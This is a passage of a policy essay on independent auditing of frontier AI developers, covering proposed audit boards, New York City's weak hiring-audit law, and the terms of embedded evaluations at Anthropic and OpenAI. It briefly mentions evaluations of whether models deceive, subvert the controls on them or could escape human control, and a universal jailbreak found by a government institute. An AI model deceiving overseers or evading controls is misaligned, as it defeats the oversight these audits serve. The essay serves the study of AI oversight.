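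The plan reserves a significant share of the board's seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, to prevent capture by industry. It also calls for varied funding and would let several governments appoint and remove board members, to prevent capture by any one government. Appointment by several governments may not work for a body with legal powers in the United States. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB's members as officers of the United States, whom only the President, a court or the head of a department may appoint. Foreign governments could probably choose members only if the board were advisory and could not fine American auditors.

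The plan leaves open who would pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on alternatives to payment by the developer, with progress by the end of 2026. They also want the body to move as fast as the private sector while a government approves its standards. These aims conflict unless the government approves only the lasting principles. Some of the report's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would presumably come under the body's supervision. These contributors know the work well, but they also have an interest in how strict the body would be.

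### Other designs

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them through an industry fee, and assign them to audits. This design is closer than the PCAOB's to what the evidence on auditor independence supports. But the fee is optional, and developers have less reason to opt in the more they have to hide.

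The Council on Foreign Relations piece discusses an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the SEC supervises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. Unlike the PCAOB, the body would have the models themselves tested for dangerous capabilities.

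Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which issuers of securities paid for their own ratings. They would let developers pay for shared testing tools but not for writing standards. This rule is stricter than the PCAOB's, and it would make the standard-writers depend on governments or donors, who can also withdraw their money.

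In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may fire a federal trade commissioner over policy despite a law restricting such removals. An article in Lawfare concludes that this decision rules out an independent federal agency for AI. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues instead for a private standards board modeled on the IASB.

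The IASB's predecessor began in 1973 as a committee of the accounting profession and remained what Gadinis calls a club for about 25 years. It changed after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. From 2001 the board's members were full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation, and in 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments. A private body can therefore become much more independent, but this one took 28 years and needed pressure from a powerful regulator. Even so, the IASB gave way to European governments in 2008. It also can't inspect auditors, so Gadinis's proposal would need someone else to check the quality of their work.

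Government institutes could do some of the testing themselves. According to Gadinis, Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release and found a universal jailbreak, a general way around its safeguards. In the United States, NIST has announced a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data to guard against leakage. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, develop the measurements and that accredited private testers apply them.

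That would help with the shortage of agreed criteria, where an audit board is weakest. But the Center's leaders answer to the commerce secretary, so the Center is better suited to measurement than to deciding which developers have failed. A board could use a government institute's tests without giving the institute control over auditors.

### New York's hiring audits

Audits can also do harm by reassuring people without checking much. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for just one of its assessments. The auditor did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. Raji and colleagues report that HireVue controlled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results.

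New York City made such audits compulsory with Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. Employers that rely heavily on automated tools to hire or promote people must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by race and sex, dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

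For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the other 373 employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its software is covered. The law applies if the software's score counts for more than any other factor, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

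The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and other employers might behave differently. But published audits were rare everywhere. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many and perhaps most tools on the market fall short of 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer has good reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could help someone sue for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation. *Null Compliance* can't prove that employers hid bad results, but the figures are what one would expect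 if they did.

New York City hardly enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

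A standards board would have fixed some of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules left auditors, or some future standard-setter, to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of Eticas, a company that audits such systems, report problems with data reliability and the choice of metrics. The city also allowed auditors to leave out impact ratios for groups that were too small. Published audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. A board could have written better rules on all these points, but those rules would have improved only the 18 existing reports and would not have affected the 373 employers without one.

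A board with power over auditors could have done more. Raji and colleagues recommend a register of audit results. If auditors had to file every completed audit there or lose their accreditation, an employer could no longer pay for an audit and hide the results. This requirement would not affect employers that never commissioned an audit. Only lawmakers could have set a minimum ratio, let the city investigate without waiting for a complaint, or narrowed the definition that let employers decide for themselves whether they needed an audit.

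Coverage should be easier to settle for frontier AI because the developers are few and well known. They could still dispute which models are covered, especially those they use only internally. If auditors aren't required to file their findings, a frontier developer could also withhold an unfavorable audit as easily as an employer in New York can.

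## Who assesses frontier AI developers today, and who sets the rules?

As of late 2026, a few non-profits and companies assess frontier developers, each on terms it negotiated with the developer. No common rules cover their work. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the developer) should see or how they should report it. OpenAI made a similar admission in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

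Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is new. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those groups mostly studied the models rather than the company. In early 2026 METR went further in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to study the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed.

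### METR at Anthropic

Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoning (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

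METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

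Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR wrote a second review covering the expected changes. METR published both reviews, though no rule required it to, and recommended that readers use the first. Manheim and his coauthors similarly want auditors to report failures that a developer has already fixed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the limits of the arrangement clearer in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

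For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

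A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Financial auditing solves this problem by having PCAOB inspectors read an auditor's confidential working papers, so someone other than the client can check the auditor without making the client's secrets public. Nobody has that role for METR. A board with a legal right to see the full report could check it and still protect Anthropic's trade secrets. This is a more specific reason to want a board than the general need for up-to-date standards.

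### Money and independence at Anthropic

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will also test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

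An assessor that declines a fee may still not be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

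The second point is correct, and any voluntary arrangement would have the same weakness. The first is harder to assess. METR's review of the February report was critical and doesn't look like the work of a captured auditor, but one review can't show that friendships never soften a judgement. Accountants have rules on which relationships disqualify an auditor and a regulator that enforces them, while METR has to decide such cases for itself.

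### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI set out its own view of outside assessment in a September document, before it signed any of its new agreements. The document lists four areas for review and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The first area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. Assessors would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. These are good questions, but the company under assessment chose them, and Manheim and his coauthors object to a business choosing its own standards.

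OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research is to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it.
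- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work, because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but work meant mainly for the developer is not an audit.

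Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one.

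That restriction removes a subject the public can't learn about in any other way, because only insiders can test a model that never leaves the company. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions. It is independent of OpenAI's managers but part of OpenAI's governance, much like the audit committee that receives a financial auditor's private findings.

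Apollo Research negotiated different protections. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz records that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

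These conversations are restricted too. When an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which makes this a poor channel for staff who want to report a problem discreetly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

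Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to attempt a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit, and it is compatible with the demand that auditors disclose failures after the developer repairs them, as long as the published report still includes the failure. Transluce has some protection against having a failure left out because it keeps editorial control over its report, apart from the two restrictions on publication.

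Manheim and his coauthors want confidentiality agreements to be public. The assessors have published summaries of theirs, but not the full text, and Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined. But each assessor had to negotiate for the right to disclose this information, because no common minimum standard guarantees it.

### Voluntary standards

The first attempt at such a minimum is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so readers can compare them with a published minimum.

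AEF-1 covers the conditions for an evaluation, such as disclosure, more than the methods of measurement. It gives METR no method for establishing whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" may be premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. This objection applies less to the conditions for an evaluation, because evaluators can agree that a developer must not suppress an unfavourable finding long before they agree on how to measure deception.

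The forum's weakness is that evaluators write their own rules. American accountants also wrote their own rules before Enron, and their professional body had more power than the forum does. A developer can hire an evaluator who ignores AEF-1.

The system for certifying AI management systems is more developed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the standard for firms that issue the certificates. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks the certification firm and can withdraw its accreditation. Frontier developers already take part in this system. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that its management system had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001.

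The certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, including for identifying risks and assigning responsibility for them. It doesn't show that a particular model is safe or that the company has estimated a risk correctly. The accreditation body checks whether the certifier audited the management system competently, so it would have no reason to repeat a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge.

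Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Higher levels require deeper access and more time, and level 4 involves continuous checks meant to withstand deliberate deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at level 1.

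METR's weeks inside Anthropic are probably progress on that scale, since its staff could interview employees and study internal data as well as test models. But an assurance level describes what the auditor can conclude, and the public must take METR's word for conclusions that rest on redacted evidence. A useful audit label would also state how much of the evidence readers can check for themselves.

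### Laws and official commitments

American law requires little outside assessment so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they can comply by reporting that this involvement was small.

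Other state bills each cover part of an audit system. Illinois SB 315 calls for annual independent audits. In California, SB 813 concerns standards for the organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study of licensing.

The first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. Developers would then have a strong reason to seek certification, but an equally strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. People could use such a registry to identify auditors, but not to judge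 the quality of their audits unless the agency inspected them.

Illinois's approach has the opposite gap. An annual audit creates demand for auditors, but somebody must still decide what they examine and who is qualified. New York's hiring law shows the risk of requiring audits without settling these questions. A year between audits is also a long time for a technology that changes this quickly.

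The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and the main federal commitment is voluntary. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling that pledge.

One critic, who sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, complains that the accord does not define who counts as independent. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI support the complaint. METR and Transluce refuse payment, Accenture accepts it, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. All four can meet the pledge, so doing so is little evidence of independence.

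The European Union has gone furthest in attaching legal consequences. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The law presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

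The requirement that an outsider do the evaluation comes from the code of practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, not from the Act. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess each model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the signatory searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is realistic because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also weakens the requirement most where they are hardest to find.

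The developer still picks the evaluator. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developer and can run its own evaluation or appoint experts to do so, so it can check a doubtful result. But unlike the PCAOB with financial auditors, it doesn't accredit evaluators or routinely inspect their work.

### The arrangements compared

The table includes the PCAOB for reference.

| Arrangement | Who writes the audit method? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who checks the auditor? | How does the method change? |
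|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Mostly the evaluators | Anthropic chooses; it pays Accenture but not METR | No outside body | Evaluators revise it themselves |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Each assessor, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI chooses; Transluce takes no fee | No outside body | Each new agreement can change it |
| AEF-1 | The forum sets working conditions; evaluators choose the tests | Developer and evaluator decide | Evaluators report on their own compliance | The forum revises the standard |
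| ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO and IEC, for management systems only | The company chooses and pays | National accreditation bodies | ISO reviews standards at least every five years |
| EU code of practice | Developer and evaluator, within the code's broad rules | The developer chooses | Nobody routinely; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | The AI Office arranges reviews of the code |
| PCAOB | The PCAOB | The audited company chooses and pays | The PCAOB | Board vote, then SEC approval |

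The system around ISO/IEC 42006 is closest in structure to the proposed board. Permanent organisations write the auditing rules, separate bodies check the auditors, and an incompetent auditor can lose its accreditation. No arrangement designed for frontier models has all of these features. But ISO/IEC 42006 covers the wrong subject for the most serious risks, a review every five years is far too slow to keep up with methods of testing models, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

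AEF-1 is closer in subject and could probably change faster, but no one enforces it. The accreditation bodies could in principle adopt AEF-1, or something like it, and check evaluators against it. But they would need staff who could recognise a poor evaluation of a frontier model, and most people with that skill work for the evaluators or the developers.
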